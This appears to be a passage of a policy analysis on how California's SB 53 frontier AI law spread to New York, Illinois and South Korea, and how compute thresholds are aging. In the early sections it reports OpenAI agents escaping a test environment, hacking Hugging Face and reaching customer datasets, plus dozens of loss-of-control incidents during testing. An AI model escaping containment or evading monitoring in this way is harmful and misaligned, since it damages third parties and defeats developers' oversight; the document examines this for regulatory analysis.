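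If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI had one framework for regulators and used another to decide on releases. SB 53 is meant to prevent this by requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish. A court could still side with OpenAI, for example if the company had done equivalent assessments and published them in another form. Outsiders can't easily check, because the law does not provide for audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and this accusation came from a watchdog reading public documents.

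SB 53's incident-reporting rules did not cover the most prominent incident to test them. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which has thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, far below either threshold. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is injured, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it.

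Under SB 1047, the company would probably have had 72 hours to report. That bill's reporting rule covered a model acting on its own or a critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. An earlier version of SB 53 was also broader than the enacted law, but lawmakers limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Pho reports that Wiener now says Newsom should have chosen SB 1047 over the narrower law.

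OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also links the request to the hack. OpenAI had already promised tighter isolation and more monitoring, so a legal duty would add little to its costs and would bind its competitors too. Bradford found the same motive among exporters that had paid to meet a foreign standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that legislators introduced bills in December 2026 to tighten the law.

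California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

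Bonta brought the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and don't depend on training compute, so staying below 10^26 would not protect a developer from this kind of lawsuit. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but a court can also order a company to change its practices or give up profits. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a civil penalty.

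Official figures on the first year are scarce. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, and the Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to recommend changes to the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law, still treats basic matters as undecided in November 2026, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework has to be. According to the report, SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The law's text only partly supports this. The emergency office can review the reports it receives, but the law gives it no power to inspect a model or demand a company's test results. The state can partly make up for this with its general powers of investigation, as when Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI.

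### Why a Californian snapshot would save nothing

SB 53 applies based on who the developer is, whereas Josephson considered one rule based on where a company trains its models and another based on where it sells them. Under SB 53, anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, and the definition does not mention California.

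Suppose a company sells Californians a version of its model saved partway through training, at 9 × 10^25 operations, and sells the finished model, at 3 × 10^26, everywhere else. The company is still a frontier developer under SB 53. It must publish a transparency report when it releases the larger model in Texas, and if its revenue is high enough, it also needs a framework for that model. Selling the earlier version would lose it some Californian customers without removing any of these duties. The plan would also have failed under SB 1047, because the developer's duties would have begun before training started.

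This way of drafting the law makes Josephson's evidence about California's AI companies more relevant than it was to a rule about sales. The state has strong leverage over developers with offices, staff and customers there. A foreign developer with no presence in California could ignore the law more easily. A domestic developer could in theory leave, but it would have to give up its Californian business to avoid the cost of writing reports.

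SB 53's wide reach is also a legal weakness, because the US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate business elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. That law applied to meat sold in California, but a duty to publish a report about a model sold only in Texas goes further. A court might limit SB 53 to models that the developer offers or uses in California.

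No company is known to sell a separate Californian version of its flagship model, but this is very weak evidence of de facto diffusion, because a separate version would save no money under SB 53. It would be good evidence if the law imposed expensive duties only on models sold in the state. Even if a court narrowed SB 53 to Californian sales, companies would have little reason to build a separate version, because publishing a report doesn't change the model customers use. SB 1047 would have been a harder test. A company that had to add safeguards that blocked profitable uses, or hold back a model altogether, would have had a real reason to look for ways to serve other markets separately.

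Companies assess a model once and sell it widely, so their frameworks also apply outside California. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers each new model wherever the customers are. This is mostly compliance with SB 53, which requires a framework for all of a large developer's frontier models. A clearer sign of diffusion would be a full framework from a company that SB 53 does not require to write one, such as a developer with revenue below $500 million or a foreign company with no business in the state.

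It is also hard to say how much of the common practice is due to California. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. OpenAI's new framework goes beyond its older one by adding loss of control. But its four dangers are the ones the European Commission lists under the AI Act, and one of them, harmful manipulation, is not among the catastrophic risks that SB 53 defines. OpenAI told *Fortune* that the document explains how its practices align with "specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI most likely wrote one document for both California and the EU, which would avoid duplicate work. If so, the effect is not due to either jurisdiction alone.

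### Federal attempts to override state law

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states to follow while there was no comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Meanwhile, the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes.

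Congress could override SB 53 by passing a statute, since valid federal law prevails over state law. In 2025 a budget bill included a broader measure, a ten-year limit on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. SB 53's reach beyond California would be an obvious target.

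In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) published a notice suggesting that it might use its own authority to override state AI laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed this, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). A federal agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and the FCC would struggle to show that its powers over communications extend to a company's plan for testing its models.

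None of these efforts had displaced SB 53 by late 2026, and California was still making new AI law. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports on the bills that Newsom had signed or vetoed by the end of September and describes a "growing tension" in how the United States governs AI. The federal government has also returned to frontier models with Executive Order 14409 (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service, the order expands voluntary national security oversight of the most advanced models but requires no license or prior approval. After the July attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation as well.

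SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the emergency office may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

If Congress copied SB 53 into national law, that would be de jure diffusion of the kind Vogel described for car exhaust. Congress let California keep setting stricter emission standards than the national one, but it might not do the same for AI. If it barred stricter state laws, California could not add the audits and broader incident reports that it gave up in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes SB 53 as the national standard because it considers the law too weak.

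## New York, Illinois and South Korea: who adopted a compute line, and who did not

Josephson's forecast covered only what companies would do voluntarily, not whether other legislatures would pass similar laws. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and South Korea chose the same figure for its AI Basic Act. Britain, Japan, China, Canada and Brazil have worked on AI policy without adopting a compute threshold.

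Similar laws do not prove de jure diffusion, since governments may arrive at them independently. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest checking who acted first and tracing how one government could have influenced another. Shared details are also useful evidence. Two legislatures might independently decide to monitor the largest models, but it is very unlikely that both would also happen to reserve their main duties for developers with $500 million in revenue.

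### Four channels

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels of de jure diffusion. In the blueprint channel, a government borrows a foreign rule because it expects the rule to serve its own goals. This is more likely when the problem is already on the borrowing government's agenda and when the foreign government regulated first and promotes its approach. Borrowing a law that has already proved successful is called learning, while borrowing one before its results are known is called imitation.

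In the multilateral channel, a rule spreads through international bodies. The OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries signed, included many ideas from an EU expert group's guidelines. In the de facto channel, companies that already follow a rule lobby for it elsewhere, and legislators find it easier to pass because it adds little to those companies' costs. In the conditionality channel, the jurisdiction that originated the rule offers others something in return for adopting it. Japan, for example, strengthened its privacy rules and received an EU decision that made data transfers easier. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the blueprint channel to matter most for AI and thought conditionality unlikely.

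### New York's law before and after SB 53

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the act's 10^26 compute threshold cannot have come from California's enacted law. Like the vetoed SB 1047, the RAISE Act combined that threshold with a $100 million cost test.

RAISE also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. According to JD Supra, a distilled model was covered if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. CSIS traces this clause to the alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025.

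Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the original article of the state's business law. Much of the replacement came from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

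| | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, plus some distilled models | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the full duties | Those that had spent over $100 million training such models | Those with revenue of $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
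| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk was unreasonable | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the revenue test as identical to California's. New York's legislature also adopted some of California's reasoning. The findings in California's SB 53 include a sentence saying that everyone's safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" when they build and release frontier models. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly repeats that sentence, as do New York's findings, where the only notable difference is an "and" in place of a "but".

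This is strong evidence for the blueprint channel. Hochul and the lawmakers were imitating SB 53, because they agreed to follow it before it had taken effect and had no results to learn from. They could, however, learn from the failure of SB 1047. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that legislators in several states were emphasizing transparency more and liability less, partly in response to the controversy over that bill.

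The de facto channel probably contributed, since a company that has to comply with SB 53 anyway would prefer a second state to require the same things. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules. Unlike the German carmakers in Vogel's account, who wanted European rules raised to California's level, the AI companies wanted New York's lowered to it.

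This is only partly a California Effect in Vogel's sense. New York's law is stricter than what the state had before 2025 but weaker than the version its legislature first passed, with maximum penalties cut by 90%. California's example seems to have made a New York law easier to pass but also limited how strict it could be.

New York kept some features of its own. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which no Californian agency can do under SB 53. According to CSIS, the final RAISE Act dropped the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft.

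Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says New York's law applies to frontier developers that make their models available in the state. This makes it closer than SB 53 to Josephson's hypothetical rule about sales. A developer might therefore use the snapshot strategy to avoid the law, offering New Yorkers only models trained with less than 10^26 operations. It would gain almost nothing, because SB 53 would still require most of the same documents for its larger models.

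### Illinois and the return of the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it "modeled substantially after" the other two states' laws. The version the Illinois General Assembly published sets the same 10^26 line and again places the heavier duties on large frontier developers. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and means of enforcement.

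Illinois's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe this as a significant step beyond California and New York in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California's legislators had dropped an audit requirement from SB 53. Wilson Sonsini explains that the Illinois developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form. The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied with its framework.

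The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but only the whistleblower rules and a duty to file disclosures with the state begin then, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework and audit duties start a year later. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

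The state's lawmakers presented the law as part of a joint effort. Dougherty (2026) reports that they based it on California's and New York's bills and estimated that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market. If that is right, the three states have a larger share of their market than the states behind California's car standards, which made up about a third of car sales. But the three states have only about a fifth of the country's population, so the estimate may partly reflect where AI companies are based rather than where their customers are.

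OpenAI's conduct fits the de facto channel. It had opposed SB 53. After California and New York had both acted, it endorsed the Illinois bill and issued a framework that matches the three states' laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws would become the basis of a national standard. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted a similar sequence in 2022, in which companies first oppose state AI laws and then lobby for a national one. OpenAI's endorsement suggests that a company will accept the third copy of a law more easily than the first, though it doesn't show that the endorsement caused the Illinois law to pass.

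The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever they operate. The audit is not yet part of a common standard, since only Illinois requires it. But a company has one safety framework for all its models, and an auditor can hardly check only the part that protects people in Illinois. If the audit requirement survives until 2028, customers in other states should benefit even without a law of their own.

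An Illinois bill would have used a compute line for a different purpose, to decide which developers could receive protection from lawsuits. Its threshold was 10^26 operations or $100 million in computing costs. A developer above it that published a safety protocol and met the bill's other conditions would not have been liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A Massachusetts bill would combine 10^26 operations with $500 million in revenue, as SB 53 does. Michigan's H.B. 4668 sets only spending thresholds, of $5 million in computing for a model and $100 million for a developer's models over twelve months.

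The governors of all three adopting states are Democrats, which fits the condition that borrowing is more likely between governments with similar concerns. But the approach also has some support on the other side of American politics. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for AEI, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The three states' laws also let developers meet some duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

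### One executive order and a small circle of experts

CSIS explains the resemblance among frontier AI laws differently. It thinks governments and companies developed the rules together between late 2023 and 2025, with many of the same people involved everywhere. It says Biden's executive order supplied the compute threshold for most state bills and a benchmark for the EU's negotiators.

Some of the same people worked on AI policy in both the EU and American states. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and a vice chair of the group that drafted the transparency part of the EU's Code of Practice. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Many of the same civil society groups worked on both the Code and the state bills, some funded by the same philanthropists.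 The same few companies lobbied in every capital, and American state legislators coordinated with one another.

This explanation is convincing for the number itself. Biden's order counted "integer or floating-point operations", and California and Illinois repeat that phrase. The AI Act counts only floating-point operations. A drafter starting from scratch, or from the European text, would have had little reason to mention integers.

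The order cannot explain the other provisions of the state laws, because it had no revenue test and did not require developers to publish safety frameworks. CSIS's own comparison shows that some of the later details spread from California. State bills had generally set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 deaths. California lowered it to 50 in the final text of SB 53, and New York, Illinois and the Massachusetts bill followed. SB 53 was also the first of the state bills to list a model's escape from human control as a risk, and the others added it later.

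Shared experts are also less of a rival explanation than they first appear, because an adviser who has worked on one law can bring its clauses to the next. New York's legislature had originally passed a different test, so the state would almost certainly not have chosen a revenue test of $500 million if California had not.

If CSIS is right about the EU's negotiators, the EU may have taken the idea of a compute threshold from the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung thought such a "Washington Effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to adopt stricter rules than the EU. The case for American influence on the EU is much weaker than the case for California's influence on New York, because the US order and the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models were taking shape at about the same time, and the EU settled on a threshold ten times lower.

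### South Korea combines European categories with an American number

South Korea enacted its AI Basic Act in January 2025, eight months before SB 53, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen describes three tracks of regulation: safety requirements for frontier models, rules for generative AI (which produces text or images), and rules for "high-impact" AI. He places the act in a series of laws that includes the EU's AI Act and a Colorado law on high-risk systems.

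South Korea's Act applies its frontier duties to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set by decree. A system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a broad and serious risk to life, physical safety or basic rights. Its provider must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report its results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. In the three American states, by contrast, training compute alone is enough to trigger at least the basic duties.

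South Korea's compute threshold is probably in force, though sources disagree about the decree. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records that the version signed on January 21, 2026, lacks the safety provisions announced during drafting. But a month earlier, Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry would finalize the decree largely as drafted. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* also describes the Act and decree together as creating baseline safety obligations, and the Korean law firm Shin & Kim gives a similar account.

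The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly and temporarily halt fines. Foreign companies without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative if they meet one of the thresholds in a draft decree. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* lists these as total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $750 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in the country over three months.

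*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials presented the frontier duties as a world first. The claim is true only among individual countries, because the EU's duties had already applied for more than five months and California's for three weeks.

South Korea's law most plausibly used both EU and American rules as blueprints. Its "high-impact" category resembles the EU's "high-risk" one, and its compute threshold matches the American figure. Korea also had domestic reasons to regulate AI. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* mentions a chatbot withdrawn in 2021 for abusive language and a 2024 scandal over sexual images that Telegram users had generated with AI. Those cases help explain rules on generative AI but not a threshold for the largest models.

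The ministry's reasons for preferring 10^26 to 10^25 are less clear. The 10^26 figure was familiar from Biden's order and the American bills that followed it. A higher threshold also suits the Act's other purpose, which is to promote the country's own AI industry. Both reasons could hold without any influence from SB 53, and the Act's use of training compute predates that law.

The other channels explain less. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit in Seoul at which companies promised to publish safety frameworks, so the multilateral channel could have spread the idea of frontier duties, but those promises contained no compute threshold. Prior compliance with European rules may have made the Korean duties cheaper for large developers, but the ministry faced calls to suspend its rules, which does not suggest that industry was asking for them. Neither the EU nor the United States is known to have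 offered Korea anything in return for a compute rule.

### What the non-adopters use

Britain relies mainly on existing regulators, each of which applies general principles to AI in its own field. Siegmann and Anderljung noted this preference in 2022. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models with the companies' cooperation, so the government can examine a model without a legal definition of "frontier". The government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill to create them by the end of 2025.

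Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that promotes research and use. The government can investigate harmful practices and give companies guidance, but the law has no fines and no compute threshold. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have set binding rules for "high-impact" systems, but it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Canada has a voluntary code for advanced generative AI.

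Brazil is the best example of a country whose AI bills drew on the EU's rules but not its compute threshold. In 2022 the lawmaker responsible for a bill in the lower house named the EU's efforts as its main inspiration, according to Siegmann and Anderljung, although that bill left most regulation to existing agencies. In December 2024 the Senate passed a different bill that is closer to the AI Act. It would ban some uses of AI and place extra duties on high-risk ones, but it contains no FLOP threshold.

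Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. These duties depend on what a service does and whom it reaches, so they can apply to a small model but not to a huge one used only inside a laboratory.

Siegmann and Anderljung had thought China was more likely than the United States to copy EU AI law, because China had often borrowed European rules on competition, chemicals and data protection. They also saw that AI might be different, because China had adopted rules for recommendation algorithms in March 2022, before the EU finished its own law, and had less need to copy foreign rules.

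A country without frontier developers has little to gain from its own compute threshold. The rule would mostly cover foreign companies that already test their models and write safety frameworks for the EU and California. The main benefit would be receiving incident reports directly. This does not apply to China, which has several large developers, or to Britain, where Google DeepMind is based.

### Copying the AI Act's categories and copying its threshold

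Other governments can borrow the AI Act's risk categories for uses of AI without adopting its compute threshold for general-purpose models. South Korea's law and the Brazilian and Canadian bills include versions of these categories. None of the governments examined here has copied the 10^25 threshold.

CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's estimates put three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By these estimates, a government that picks the American threshold of 10^26 instead of the EU's 10^25 leaves out most of the models that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk. The estimates depend on figures that many developers keep secret.

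The duties look more alike. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. This similarity is poor evidence that anyone copied the EU, since the leading companies had safety frameworks before the EU's duties began. The EU's Code also covers risks to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation, which the American states have left out.

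Ziosi and twelve co-authors argue that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. Two of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Scott Singer, also helped write the expert report behind the law, so they know it well but have a stake in its importance. So far, all the clear cases of copying from SB 53 are American. South Korea is the only other country covered here with the same compute threshold, and it could have taken that from Biden's order.

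| Jurisdiction | Compute line | Other conditions | Status | Likely source of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, executive order | 10^26 | None for large general models | October 2023 to January 2025 | Original |
| European Union | 10^25 | Model offered on the EU market | Duties since August 2025 | Developed alongside the US order |
| California | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue for full duties | In force since January 2026 | US order, through SB 1047 |
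| South Korea | 10^26 | Most advanced technology and serious risk | In force since January 2026, fines suspended at first | Probably the US order or American bills |
| New York | 10^26 | Model available in the state; $500 million in revenue for full duties | From January 2027 | US order and SB 1047; most other terms from SB 53 |
| Illinois | 10^26 | Heavier duties for large developers | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
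| Massachusetts | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue | Bill | SB 53 |
| Michigan | None | Spending of $5 million and $100 million | Bill | Spending tests resemble the first RAISE Act |
| Britain | None | Existing regulators and voluntary testing | No frontier law by the end of 2025 | – |
| Japan | None | Guidance without fines | Law passed in 2025 | – |
| China | None | Type and reach of the service | Rules since 2022 | – |
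| Canada | None | "High-impact" uses | Bill died in January 2025 | – |
| Brazil | None | Prohibited and high-risk uses | Senate passed a bill in December 2024 | – |

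## Strong models below the line, and the 2026 proposals to lower it

The American laws use 10^26 operations to pick out the most advanced models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

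Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, added the same day that some of the models took far less than 10^26 FLOPs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The totals include post-training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, so Anthropic did not get under 10^26 by leaving out reinforcement learning.

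Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that took more than 10^26. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models and now thinks some of them were probably below 10^26, so even a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three. Epoch AI's count of three models above 10^26 in May 2026 depends on similar estimates and may also be too high.

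### One model for every market, outside the law

A company has to choose between one version and two only if the law covers its model. Suppose its best model took 6 × 10^25 operations. That is below California's threshold, so the company has no duties under the law and sells the same model in Sacramento and Houston. An observer might credit the law for the single version, but the company would have done the same without it. The lack of a separate Californian flagship is therefore even weaker evidence of diffusion, since some flagships may have been below the threshold.

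Efficient training also changes Josephson's snapshot argument. He expected companies to escape the rule with a weaker version, which would lose them customers. But a company with good enough training methods can stay below the compute threshold with a model that competes with the best, and sell it everywhere. It doesn't have to pay for a second version, and it doesn't lose customers to a stronger rival.

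The EU's threshold covers more of these models. McCandlish expects a 10^25 line to cover more Claude models, which implies that some lie between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU already presumes systemic risk. Safety work that Anthropic does on those models because of European law can benefit customers elsewhere, though California's law doesn't require it.

### When one model crosses the line

A company that becomes a frontier developer under California's law because of one model keeps that status when it later releases models below 10^26. But its main duties, the transparency reports and the safety framework, cover only models above that threshold. If Fable crossed the threshold and most other Claude models did not, Anthropic is a frontier developer with many products outside these duties.

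New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions, so they have the same gap. South Korea's rule applies to each system separately, and the EU also attaches its extra duties to individual models.

A company may still apply its framework to models below the compute threshold, for the same reason that it uses one framework in every country. It saves less by doing so, though, because each additional model needs its own tests.

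According to 凤凰网, McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 line for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. The state, however, said the attack was not covered because the harm was too small. If so, lowering the compute threshold alone would not have made the attack reportable.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says SB 53 was narrowed by, among other changes, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to make adjustments by regulation. As a result, only the legislature can change California's threshold, while the European Commission can adjust the EU's itself.

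### How fast a fixed threshold ages

Ho and colleagues' estimate that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year gives a rough schedule. If a model takes C₀ operations today, a model of the same ability t years from now takes

C(t) = C₀ ÷ 6^t

For a model that starts exactly at the American threshold, with Denain and Wu's cost range and constant chip prices, the schedule is:

| Time | Operations for the same ability | Cost of the run |
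|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | $120 million to $560 million |
| After 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | $20 million to $93 million |
| After about 15 months | 10^25 | $12 million to $56 million |
| After 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3 million to $16 million |

After about 15 months, a developer could match the original model without crossing even the EU's threshold. The wait would be 25 months if the compute needed to match it fell threefold a year, and 12 months if it fell tenfold.

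The schedule may be too fast for small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient. If real methods behave like this, each further reduction in compute loses part of the efficiency gain that made it possible. The gap between 10^26 and 10^25 is much smaller than the gap in Davidson's example, so the effect on the 15-month figure could be modest.

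Some of the efficiency comes from post-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss at the end of pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on that index, against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the better pre-training result. Anthropic used different test settings for different models, which could account for a three-point gap but less easily for the twelve points between the OpenAI models.

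### More models above the line as well

Developers have also been training larger models, so more models exceed any fixed threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. A fixed threshold can cover more models every year and still miss a growing number of capable ones, because the best-funded companies keep training larger models while other developers train more capable models with little compute.

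The forecast for 10^26 now looks high. The number of models would have to nearly triple every year to grow from the three Epoch AI counted in May 2026 to even 45 by the end of 2028. For 10^25, where Epoch counted about eighteen, doubling every year would be enough to reach the low end of the forecast. Anthropic's disclosure is another reason to doubt the 10^26 forecast, since it shows a leading company could advance the frontier without a training run of that size.

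Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models each year. That keeps the regulator's workload stable, but the threshold rises with the largest run. A model dangerous enough to cover in 2026 could fall below the threshold in 2028 because another company had trained a far bigger one, even though the older model would be no safer.

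Companies' total computing has grown much faster than Anthropic's figures for single models suggest. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At Denain and Wu's prices, a run of 10^26 operations would cost between 1% and 6% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic also needs computing power to serve customers, run experiments and run its agents, and a threshold for individual models counts almost none of that.

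### Anthropic's federal draft and the start-up objection

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The competitors' flagship models may already be above 10^26, in which case lowering the threshold would cover fewer additional models of theirs.

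By October an Anthropic draft of a federal bill was circulating in Congress. *Politico* obtained the confidential text, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model that threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 defines a catastrophe with the same numbers, but uses them only to decide what companies must assess and report. The draft would restore something like the release ban that California gave up after the veto of SB 1047.

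David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the threshold of 10^25 operations. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the text would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He thought compliance costs could give the richest laboratories an advantage.

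Anthropic published its own figures four days later, which weaken the second argument. If most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26, then several models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the compute of the proposed threshold. The 10^27 figure may still be right for the very largest models. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27.

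The worry about start-ups is more serious. A well-funded start-up can already pay for a training run of 10^25 operations, and cheaper chips will put one within reach of others. Start-ups that never train a large model could be affected too. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and anyone can download it. If the law counts the original developer's computation toward the total of a company that adapts the model, a firm with ten employees could become a frontier developer by doing a little fine-tuning. SB 53 doesn't settle whether that computation counts, but few downloadable models reach its 10^26 threshold. The EU's one-third rule for adapted models avoids the problem.

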